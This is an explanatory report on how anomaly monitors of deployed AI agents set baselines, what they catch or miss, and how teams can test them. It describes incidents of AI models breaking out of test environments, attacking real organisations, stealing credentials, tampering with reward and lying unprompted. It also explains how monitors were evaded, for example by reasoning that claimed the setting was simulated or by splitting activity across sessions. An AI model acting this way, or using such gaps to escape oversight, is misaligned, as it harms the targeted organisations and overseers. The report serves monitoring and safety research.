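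To test what flawed training environments can do to a model, Anthropic also trained one on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its restricted computing environment, attacked other simulated systems and tampered with its own reward. The model from before this training misbehaved less in the same cybersecurity simulations. Anthropic suspects that remaining flaws in its training environments contributed to the security incidents it disclosed in 2026.

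The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A team with an anomaly monitor could do the same by requiring a written reason for each dismissal and keeping dismissed cases out of the baseline until a second person has checked them. It could also occasionally rescore recent sessions against the oldest trusted baseline it still has, to see how much new behaviour its reviewers have accepted since.

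## What do monitors of deployed AI agents treat as normal, and what has been caught or missed?

A monitor for AI agents usually reads *traces*, each of which records the steps an agent took in one run. A team needs traces of normal runs to build the monitor and traces of abnormal runs to test it. Normal traces are easy to collect, but traces of misbehaviour are scarce, so researchers mostly create their own.

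*TraceAegis*, the monitor that works from network-gateway logs, is one example. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, and Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, describe two others:

| Monitor | Normal examples | What it scores | Test anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TraceAegis* | Past tool calls by agents in healthcare and corporate purchasing | The order of the calls, then whether their content fits together | Runs with an unfamiliar order or inconsistent content |
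| TrajAD (Liu and colleagues) | Expert runs from a public collection, filtered by a language model | The whole run, including the agent's reasoning | Copies of normal runs with an error introduced partway through |
| Trajectory Guard (Advani) | 5,752 runs from two public collections | Whether the actions suit the task and form a familiar sequence | Copies of normal runs with one to three bad steps added, plus failures from two outside collections |

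### Learning the order of tool calls

One of the agents in *TraceAegis* decides which clinic departments a patient should visit. It normally looks up the symptoms, analyses the patient's description and then calls a tool for each relevant department. The monitor assigns every tool a level based on how early it appeared in past runs. Tools on the same level can run in any order, so a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort may go to orthopaedics or psychiatry first. If the agent calls the orthopaedics tool before looking up any symptoms, the monitor flags the run.

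Runs that pass this check go through a second, which tests whether the content of the calls is consistent. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails the second check, even though the order of its calls is familiar.

New reference runs can add relationships between tools but never remove ones learned earlier. This probably makes the method sensitive to contamination. Suppose a purchasing agent in one reference run pays a supplier before anyone has approved the purchase. The payment tool could then move up to the level of the approval tool, and the monitor would accept the two in either sequence from then on. A single bad run could do this however large the reference set is. The content check might still catch an early payment, but the rules for that check come from the same runs.

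The researchers tested the monitor on a benchmark with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs in each of the two settings. It achieved an F1 score of 0.93 in healthcare and 0.96 in purchasing. The *F1 score* combines two rates into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is precision, the share of flagged runs that are bad, and R is the detection rate. F1 reaches 1 only if the monitor catches every bad run without a false alarm, and a low P or a low R lowers it.

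### Why averaging the steps fails

Advani first tried a simple method that averaged the embeddings of a run's steps and gave the result to a standard anomaly detector. The best of three detectors caught 57% of the altered runs with a precision of 0.86, for an F1 of 0.69. The other two had F1 scores of 0.55 and 0.53, lower than the 0.63 or so that a monitor would get by flagging all 836 altered runs and all 1,000 normal ones.

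Averaging across steps weakens the evidence from a single abnormal step. In a ten-step run, one step far from anything normal moves the average by only a tenth of that distance.

Advani then trained an embedding model to place each task close to its own list of actions and far from the actions of other tasks, which raised F1 to about 0.82. The method needs no examples of misbehaviour because it uses runs from other tasks as mismatches. These runs serve as Steinwart and colleagues' comparison distribution µ, so the method should be good at detecting an agent that does the wrong task, but less good at detecting one that does its assigned task by forbidden means. The method also ignored the order of the steps and transferred poorly between log formats.

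The final version adds a network that reads the steps in order, compresses them into 128 numbers and tries to reconstruct the sequence. During training, it minimises

total loss = matching loss + 0.5 × reconstruction loss

so it learns both which actions suit a task and which sequences are familiar. Its F1 was 0.88 on one collection and 0.94 on the other. On a separate validation set, matching alone scored 0.82, reconstruction alone 0.75 and the two together 0.92.

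F1 falls when bad runs are rare, as does the share of flags that are real. Advani's precision and detection rates imply that the monitor flagged about 5% of normal runs. If only one run in 10,000 were bad, its F1 would drop from 0.92 to about 0.004. The scores in *TraceAegis* would also fall in ordinary use, since nearly a fifth of the runs in its benchmark are abnormal.

### Do artificial faults resemble real misbehaviour?

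Liu and colleagues created faulty runs by altering a normal run partway through and having a language model continue from there. The altered runs fall into three groups: the agent fails at the task, wastes steps, or carries on when the task is impossible or already finished. The researchers paired 31,742 altered runs with their originals and used most of them to train TrajAD, a small language model, to recognise the faults and locate the first bad step. Because it was trained on named faults, TrajAD is a classifier rather than a pure anomaly monitor. An agent could use its output to return to the point just before the mistake and try again.

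Human reviewers of 500 samples agreed with the assigned category in 96.2% of cases and with the location of the error in 94.5%. This shows that the altered runs contain the intended faults, but working agents may commit different ones. In many altered runs, a language model also wrote everything after the error, so a classifier could learn to detect the change in writing style instead of the error.

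Advani used GPT-5 to add steps that were plausible in form but logically inconsistent with the rest of the run. In one example, an agent updating a family's phone contract also searches for new apps to download. Real misconduct can be much more coherent. When a coding agent finds the official fix in a project's history and copies it, every step serves the task, so a monitor that looks for steps that don't belong would find little.

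The added steps also make the altered runs longer, and length alone explained part of the success of Naagarajan and Streif's activation monitor. Advani acknowledges that testing on faults written by GPT-5 risks circularity, and used two outside collections as a check. Advani's monitor caught 86% of 3,802 abnormal runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failures by groups of agents. But neither test included normal runs, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Some of these runs may also have looked abnormal only because they came from unfamiliar systems.

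*TraceAegis* reports that its monitor detected attacks by a technology company's own red team. This is better evidence because the attacks did not come from the paper's own benchmark. But a red team chooses what to try, and an agent that misbehaves without any attacker may do something the red team did not try.

### When a language model sees only the unusual sessions

*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Agent Anomaly Detection, a commercial version of this kind of monitoring that was in private preview with a limited group of customers in September 2026. Simple statistical models scan all of an agent's traffic for unusual sessions. A language model then examines only those sessions and explains any problem it finds. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a further stage that analyses individual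 tool calls. The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

The language model checks for misuse of tools or privileges, runaway loops, excessive use of resources, and agents that abandon their assigned role. It gets more information than a gateway monitor because customers must record the agent's prompts and responses. But it analyzes only the sessions that the statistical models select, and Google Cloud does not specify in the overview which past sessions those models treat as normal.

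Google gives the example of an agent with a tool that lists a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. Nothing fails and the agent breaks no explicit policy, but the pattern may still be unusual.

Suppose the catalogue has 20,000 items, so the agent makes 200 calls. If normal sessions average three calls with a standard deviation of two, this one is 98.5 standard deviations above average. The language model then reads the conversation and may be able to tell whether the user is checking stock or copying the catalogue for a competitor.

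If the user spreads the work over 50 sessions of four calls each, every session is half a standard deviation above average, so the statistical models pass all of them and the language model never reads any. If the company's agents export the full catalogue every night, a session of 200 calls is ordinary, so the statistical models also pass one in which a departing employee takes a copy.

The detection rate of such a system is the product of two rates:

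detection rate = share of bad sessions selected × share of those that the language model recognises

In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 sessions, 100 are bad. The statistical models select 10,000 sessions for the language model to read, including 40 of the bad ones. If the language model recognises 90% of those 40, the system catches 36. Even a perfect language model would catch only 40, because it would never read the other 60.

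The arrangement does save work and money, though. If the language model wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions it reads, reviewers receive about 100 false alarms along with the 36 correct ones. An anomaly monitor alone would send them all 10,000 sessions. Having the language model read every session would be far more expensive and, at the same false alarm rate, would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

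A detector that Google later added to the product suggests how much the choice of warning signs matters. *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test on simulated reviews of legal documents. Some users deliberately made the assistant produce useless text, which costs money because providers charge by the amount of text. The detector checks every session for signs of this, such as a sharp rise in text from one reply to the next, and has a language model read the suspicious ones. With the detector, the share of wasteful sessions caught rose from 29% to 76%, with no additional false alarms on demanding but legitimate work.

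The improvement came from adding a detector for a named problem, but nearly a quarter of the wasteful sessions still went undetected. The published figures do not separate sessions that the statistical checks missed from those that the language model checked but did not flag. Google also plans to let customers describe their own anomalies in ordinary language, combine them with fixed rules and test them on past traffic, which would help with problems customers can already describe.

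### How Anthropic found four intrusions

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for similar events and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

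The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic's released products have.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach its fictional target, found a real company with nearly the same name and attacked it in four separate runs. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

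The search had missed a batch of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and repeatedly tried to abandon the task, but another configuration error prevented it from stopping. It eventually gained administrator access to an outsider's machine. This resembles TrajAD's category of continuing with an impossible task, except that the model had tried to stop.

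Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, with no others of similar or greater severity. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one for every 1.3 million transcripts Claude reviewed.

These scans looked for specific signs rather than comparing transcripts with a baseline, so they were not anomaly detection. A public web address counted as a sign of internet access however many transcripts it appeared in. But the wider scan had the same limitation as Google's product, because Claude reviewed only the transcripts that the initial scan had flagged.

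The incidents had gone unnoticed partly because nobody was looking at most of the runs, and no choice of baseline lets a monitor catch an incident in a run it never receives. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. If a company reviews a random 10% of its runs, an incident confined to one run has a 90% chance of escaping review, and one that spans four runs still has a 66% chance.

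Delay also has consequences outside the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* observes that companies are legally required to report incidents only once they know about them.

### Would other monitors have noticed?

Anthropic later ran several of its existing monitors on transcripts of the three incidents it had found first. One was the classifier from Claude Code's "auto mode", which checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks dangerous ones. Another was an offline monitor, in which language models review transcripts after the event:

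| Incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Result of the offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, probably only because the model had described the harm |

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the offline monitor to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the prompts, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

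Anthropic suspects that auto mode blocked so little of the research model's activity because the run looked like a regular exercise. The classifier also had instructions not to block the intended activities of such exercises. These monitors follow instructions rather than a learned statistical baseline, but the result shows how an expectation about the setting can make an intrusion look acceptable.

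Anthropic's classifiers for cyberattacks, by contrast, flagged over 40% of the turns in each incident, including many from before the model had reached the internet. They would have stopped all three intrusions, but they would also stop ordinary security tests, so Anthropic does not use them in those tests. Newer monitors that Anthropic built to detect escapes from test environments caught the behaviour reliably.

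### Security exercises or ordinary coding as the baseline

Anthropic reports no test of a statistical anomaly monitor on these runs, so the comparison that follows is analysis, with frequencies estimated from the nature of the work:

| Behaviour in the incidents | Among ordinary coding sessions | Among security exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in with someone else's password | Very rare | Common |
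| Scanning thousands of addresses | Very rare | Familiar, though perhaps not on this scale |
| Connecting to a public website | Common | Rare, if the exercises really are isolated |
| Publishing a software package | Occasional | Rare |
| Seeking a phone number to open an e-mail account | Very rare | Very rare |

Suppose a monitor counts attempts to log in with other people's passwords, and its baseline is 1,000 security exercises. If 600 of them contain at least as many attempts as the run that attacked a real company, that run's conformal p-value is 601 / 1,001, or about 60%, so it looks normal. If the baseline is instead 1,000 ordinary coding sessions, and none contains that many attempts, the p-value is 1 / 1,001, or about 0.1%, and a monitor with a 1% cut-off flags the run.

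The coding baseline therefore catches the intrusion, but it would also flag most of the harmless exercises. The real and simulated attacks use much the same techniques, and the important difference is who owns the target machine. A monitor that doesn't record ownership can't separate the two with either baseline.

Connections to public addresses are a more useful feature, provided the baseline consists of properly isolated security exercises. Coding agents routinely download software from the internet, so the connection would look normal against a baseline of coding runs. It could also look normal against a baseline of security exercises if that baseline included other runs from the misconfigured environment.

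The length of the runs would also make detection harder. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it found the real company. It lost access to the company's system about 150 actions later. If a monitor averaged all the steps, the legitimate part of the exercise would dominate the average. Advani's sequence model would probably perform poorly too, since its F1 fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of 11 or more.

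A list of permitted targets would address the problem more directly than a better baseline. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to state in every prompt which systems a model may attack, and to give the same list to a monitor that can end the run. The monitor can then flag the first connection to any other system, even if such connections have become common.

### Who notices an incident?

An anomaly revealed at least one incident in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on when the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute declared a security incident after general monitoring detected unusual network traffic. This detection did not depend on the model's account of what it was doing, which had misled the offline monitor in the other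 Mythos 5 incident.

Some of the organisations that AI agents entered detected the intrusion, and others did not. Hugging Face detected and contained the agent in its systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Anthropic made contact with two of the three organisations affected by its first three incidents, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The public registry where Mythos 5 published its malicious package removed it automatically within about an hour, but by then the 15 systems had installed it.

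METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests of what models can do. METR had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, and it chose these 18 cases after a quick review of cheating attempts. Another 24 come from public documents that METR searched using an AI agent, including 21 cases from Anthropic's reports on its own models. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously. This is how METR learned of the cases, but the people who first noticed them may have done so in other ways.

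The collection can't show what share of incidents monitors catch, because it contains only cases that someone noticed and disclosed. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

METR also concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases, because none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its task and acted deceptively, and in five it took steps that might have fooled a user even on closer inspection. But an anomaly monitor flags only what looks unusual, so it would miss logged cheating that is common in its reference set.

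## How can a baseline be tested before anyone relies on it?

A monitor may raise few alarms because the agents are behaving well or because its baseline treats misconduct as normal. A team cannot tell which from the alarm count alone, so it has to test the monitor in other ways.

### Planting known misbehaviour

The most direct test is to mix sessions containing known misconduct with ordinary ones and count how many the monitor flags. The team needs a separate count for each kind of misconduct, because an average can hide a kind that the monitor nearly always misses.

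Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained a classifier to detect lies from a model's activations. Its AUROC was 0.94 on a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.98 on one with 70 billion. The researchers had instructed the models to tell most of these lies, but the larger model told 122 of its 2,928 lies without being instructed to. The classifier caught 2% of these spontaneous lies and 9% of the smaller model's. If it had caught every instructed lie, it would have detected 96% of the larger model's lies overall, despite missing nearly all the spontaneous ones.

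The spontaneous lies were subtle, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the honest answer did, so Hollinsworth and colleagues don't conclude that the detector is broken. Still, an operator presumably cares most about lies that nobody requested.

Detection depends on the setting as well as the kind of misconduct. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, built an anomaly monitor that measures how activations change from one layer to the next. They tested it on prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model processes. The monitor flagged all the malicious code hidden in e-mails and between 43% and 100% of the malicious code hidden in programming questions, depending on the model. Code is normal in a programming question but not in an e-mail, so a team should plant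 the same attack in every setting where its agents work.

The test should also use the threshold the team plans to use in practice. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes an activation monitor for prompt injections with an AUROC of 0.92. At a threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had carried out the attack. One reason is that the AUROC compared single attempts, while the threshold applied to cases of ten attempts each. But a monitor with a high AUROC can miss every attack even without this mismatch. Suppose 8% of acceptable sessions score higher than every bad one, and the other 92% score lower. The AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold with a 5% false alarm rate is above the scores of all the bad sessions, so the monitor catches none of them.

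Planted misconduct may be easier to detect than the real thing. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that clearly separated models with planted backdoors from ordinary ones, but gave only a modest signal for the censorship of certain topics in released Chinese models. *Did you lie?* (2026) discusses whether models trained to lie for such tests hold the beliefs they are supposedly lying about, since they may not. Tests with planted misconduct can therefore reveal definite weaknesses in a monitor, but a monitor that passes them may still miss the same misconduct in a real session.

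### Measuring false alarms group by group

The conformal p-value's limit on false alarms does not apply to work from a new source. If the reference sessions are all programming and the legal department then starts using the agents, the monitor could flag every legal session without contradicting the theorem.

Even without such a change, an unlucky reference set can give too many false alarms. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the true rate across possible reference sets:

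true false alarm rate ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k), where k = (n + 1)α, rounded down

In this formula, n is the number of reference cases used to compute the ranks, α is the intended rate, and Beta is a family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1. With 1,600 reference cases and an intended rate of 1%, k is 16, and about 3% of teams would have a true rate above 1.5%.

An acceptable overall false alarm rate can also hide very different rates for different kinds of work. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) grouped a model's safe responses into clusters of similar ones. With a threshold that flagged 5% of safe responses overall, their detector flagged none in 71 of the 98 clusters they examined and more than half in seven others. On two kinds of harmless text that were absent from the reference data, the false alarm rate ranged from 12%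 to 92% across six models.

Gao found a similar problem with agents. Thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate gave 18.7% and 20.0% on new tasks, although neither the code nor the thresholds had changed. At the stricter threshold, a monitor that read only text raised two false alarms, both on tasks in the messaging program Slack. That was 14% of the acceptable Slack cases, compared with 2.7% of acceptable cases overall. Two false alarms are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to collect more data on Slack tasks.

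Separate measurements require a lot of data. Suppose a team sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent acceptable cases. The true false alarm rate exceeds α only if all m cases happened to score below the top α of the distribution, which has a probability of (1 − α)^m. To keep that probability at 5% or less, the team needs

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

This gives 59 cases for a false alarm rate of 5% and 299 for a rate of 1%. A team with four tasks, three user groups and two model versions has 24 combinations, so it needs 7,176 acceptable sessions to set a 1% threshold for each. In one of Gao's tests, only 23 independent cases were available, so the procedure set no threshold and raised no alarms. Reporting zero false alarms for such a monitor would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the monitor can detect anything.

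### Reading what the monitor passed

Nobody can plant a kind of misconduct that they haven't thought of. A random sample of unflagged sessions may contain one. If a share r of the unflagged sessions are bad, the chance that n random ones are all acceptable is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

r ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. It gives the upper 95% limit on the rate when n is above about 30.

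If reviewers find no misconduct in 3,000 random unflagged sessions, up to 0.1% of all unflagged sessions could still be bad, or 1,000 in a million. Suppose the monitor has correctly flagged 90 bad sessions and passed a million others. Its detection rate could be anywhere from about 8% (90 / 1,090) to 100%. If the reviewers find one bad session among the 3,000, the 0.1% limit rises to about 0.16%.

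The rule assumes that the sampled sessions are independent and that reviewers recognise all the misconduct in them. If reviewers recognise only half of it, the limit doubles to 6 / n. If the 3,000 sessions come from only 30 accounts and misconduct tends to involve a whole account, the sample is closer to 30 independent cases than to 3,000.

Random review is best at finding common misconduct, which is what an anomaly monitor is most likely to miss. If 3% of unflagged sessions involve the same shortcut, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Random review is much less likely to find rare incidents. Anthropic's search for intrusions found about one relevant run for every 1.3 million transcripts that Claude reviewed, so a random sample of 3,000 of those transcripts would have had about a 0.2% chance of including one.

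The same rule applies to planted cases, so a monitor that catches all 30 examples of one kind could still miss nearly 10% of that kind.

### Changing the reference set

Some verdicts depend on which acceptable sessions happened to be in the reference set. A team can find these verdicts by refitting the monitor on different reference sets and listing the sessions whose verdict changes.

*Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) does this by drawing 200 new sets at random from the original one, with some cases repeated and others left out. The standard deviation of a session's score across these sets is its instability, T. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that the verdict reverses is

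Φ(−|s − t| / T)

where s is the session's score, t is the threshold, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. With a score of 2.8, a threshold of 3 and an instability of 0.4, the chance is 31%. Instability falls with the square root of the number of reference cases, so four times as many would reduce it to 0.2 and the chance of a reversal to 16%. A team could send such borderline sessions to a person. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection* (2023) discusses detectors that withhold a verdict when their confidence in it is too low.

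A verdict can stay the same across redrawn reference sets and still be wrong. In the earlier one-feature example, misbehaviour in 20% of the reference data lowered a typical bad session's score from 6 to 1.8, below the threshold of 3. Randomly redrawn reference sets would also be about 20% bad, so the monitor would keep passing that session. But if all the bad reference sessions came from one team, leaving that team's sessions out of the reference data would restore the score to 6, and the monitor would flag the session.

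A useful test removes whole teams, months or model versions from the baseline, as well as redrawing cases at random. The verdicts that change show what each group causes the monitor to accept, but someone still has to read the sessions, because the omitted team might have been the only one that migrates data. Removing one group won't reveal a fault that every group shares.

### Showing the detector what abnormal looks like

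These tests can reveal that a baseline is blind to some kind of misconduct, but they don't fix it. The main alternative is to tell the monitor what to look for. A mild form of this is *outlier exposure*, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They trained a classifier on its ordinary task while also showing it a large, varied collection of unrelated examples. The training minimised

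loss on normal examples + λ × loss on outliers

where λ sets how much the outliers count. The second loss was lowest when the classifier spread its confidence evenly over all its labels, so low confidence became a sign of an anomaly.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on outliers from collections not used in training. For a classifier of small photographs, with the threshold set to catch 95% of outliers, the average false alarm rate fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, with the threshold set to catch 90%, it fell from 42.4% to 4.9%. Images distorted with noise did not work as training outliers, because the network memorised the pattern of the noise.

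The collection of outliers is, in Steinwart and colleagues' terms, a sample from the comparison distribution µ, so someone still has to guess what anomalies look like. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved detection on most of their benchmarks but not on handwritten digits, probably because digits look very different from natural photographs. Outlier exposure also lowered the classifier's accuracy by over 10% when familiar kinds of object appeared under changed conditions. *GAFD-CC* (2025) also warns of a bias towards the kinds of outlier used in training.

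Later work tries to rely on fewer real outliers. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of factory machines, for which there are many recordings of normal operation but very few of defects. It argues that a detector should be able to use however many outliers are available. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes methods that generate artificial outliers, and notes that making them varied and representative is still difficult.

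### Are labelled examples better than anomaly scores?

Training a classifier on labelled misbehaviour goes further than outlier exposure. Chen and colleagues compared such a classifier with seven anomaly detectors on the same activations. The unsafe cases were harmful requests, hateful language and attacks designed to get around safeguards. The table gives the AUROC and the detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate:

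| Model | Classifier, AUROC | Best anomaly detector, AUROC | Classifier, detection rate | Best anomaly detector, detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.982 | 0.794 | 88% | 36% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.993 | 0.914 | 96% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.972 | 0.937 | 91% | 46% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.993 | 0.942 | 96% | 64% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.990 | 0.925 | 95% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.983 | 0.904 | 94% | 64% |

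On the five larger models, the classifier's AUROC is only 0.04 to 0.08 higher than the best anomaly detector's, but it catches 22 to 45 percentage points more of the unsafe cases. The comparison also favours anomaly detection because it uses the best detector for each model. That detector differs from model to model, and a team without labelled misbehaviour could not tell which one to choose.

Chen and colleagues argue that this gap is a reasonable trade-off for not having to know the misbehaviour in advance. A classifier can fail badly on cases unlike its training examples. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes that a lie detector can be nearly perfect on data like its training data and worse than guessing on other data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on one collection of lies and used it on another. With the threshold set to catch 99% of lies, it wrongly flagged roughly half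 of the smaller model's honest answers.

Some classifiers transfer well, though. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on artificial conversations reached an average AUROC above 0.91 on real data from other sources. They were trained to recognise situations where a mistake could cause serious harm. That may be easier to learn from examples than misconduct, which an agent can carry out in many ways.

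A small number of labels can also improve an anomaly detector. Chen and colleagues used 1% of the unsafe cases and 1% of the new harmless text to rescale the scores separately in each cluster. On a test that included the new harmless text, one detector's AUROC had ranged from 0.27 to 0.75 across models, and it rose to at least 0.96 on every model. The false alarm rate on that text fell to at most 4.1%. But the labelled examples came from the same sources as the test cases, so the result does not show how the detector would handle the next unfamiliar task. Labelling 1% can also require many examples, such as about 600 for one cluster that contained over 60,000 unsafe responses.

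A team that has good examples of some kinds of misconduct should train a classifier on them and use anomaly scores to look for other kinds. To measure how much the anomaly scores add, the team can leave one of the known kinds out of the classifier's training data, then test both the classifier and the anomaly scores on it.

### Does a second baseline help?

Suppose two monitors each have a false alarm rate of 1%, and either can raise an alarm. If they always flag the same acceptable sessions, the combined rate is 1%. If they never do, it is 2%. If their errors are independent, it is 1.99%. The gain in detection depends on how far their misses differ:

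bad sessions caught by either = caught by A + caught by B − caught by both

If each monitor catches 60 of 100 bad sessions, the result is:

| Caught by both | Caught by at least one |
|---|---|
| 60 | 60 |
| 36 (independent misses) | 84 |
| 20 | 100 |

A fair comparison between one monitor and a pair keeps the total number of false alarms the same. To keep the pair within 1%, each monitor might need a stricter threshold with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. If each then catches 52 bad sessions and 50 of these are the same, the pair catches 54, fewer than either monitor caught alone at the 1% rate.

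Johnston and colleagues found that different detectors tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which suggests that applying another formula to the same activations may add little. But their correlations compare average performance, so they don't show whether the detectors miss the same individual cases. A team can check this by running two monitors on its planted cases and counting the ones that both miss. Monitors whose baselines rest on different information, such as an agent's past behavior and its written task, seem more likely to miss different cases.

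False alarms also accumulate when one monitor checks repeatedly. Gao calculates that a 5% false alarm rate on each attempt becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent attempts at the same task. The false alarm rate can therefore be much higher for a whole session than for a single step, and reviewers have to deal with the whole session.

Pooling weak evidence from many sessions can raise the false alarm rate above its intended level. Fisher's method, a standard way to pool evidence, combines many p-values into one test of whether anything in a batch is abnormal. It assumes that the p-values are independent, but conformal p-values that share a reference set tend to be too low or too high together. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many new cases as reference cases, a test with an intended false alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 20%. They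 also provide a correction.

### What should the documentation record?

Someone who inherits a monitor cannot work out from its scores what it treats as normal. Gao proposes eight entries for the record of an activation monitor:

- what it is meant to detect
- what other information was available at that moment
- what counts as a separate case
- when it takes its reading
- what one alarm covers, such as a step or a whole session
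- which simpler monitor it was compared with
- how the team set the threshold
- what the monitor and its alarms cost

The baseline needs its own entries. An invented record for a coding agent might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | 12,400 sessions from two departments, all with one named model version |
| Dates | 1 March to 30 April |
| Exclusions | 41 sessions with confirmed misconduct, and 300 harmless sessions from a week of software deployments |
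| Review | Two people read 3,000 random sessions and found no misconduct; nobody read the rest |
| Test results | Detection rate for each planted kind, and false alarm rate for each task and user group |
| Expiry | 31 October, or earlier if the model, its tools or its users change |

The exclusions help explain later alarms, such as those at the next deployment. The review entry should state how many sessions people read, since "reviewed data" could mean anything from a complete check to a quick look at the highest scores. Here, up to 0.1% of the reference sessions, or about 12, could still contain misconduct.

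The expiry entry should specify who will repeat the tests and decide whether to renew the baseline. It should also specify what will replace the monitor if that person does not renew the baseline, because the software will keep producing scores from the outdated one.
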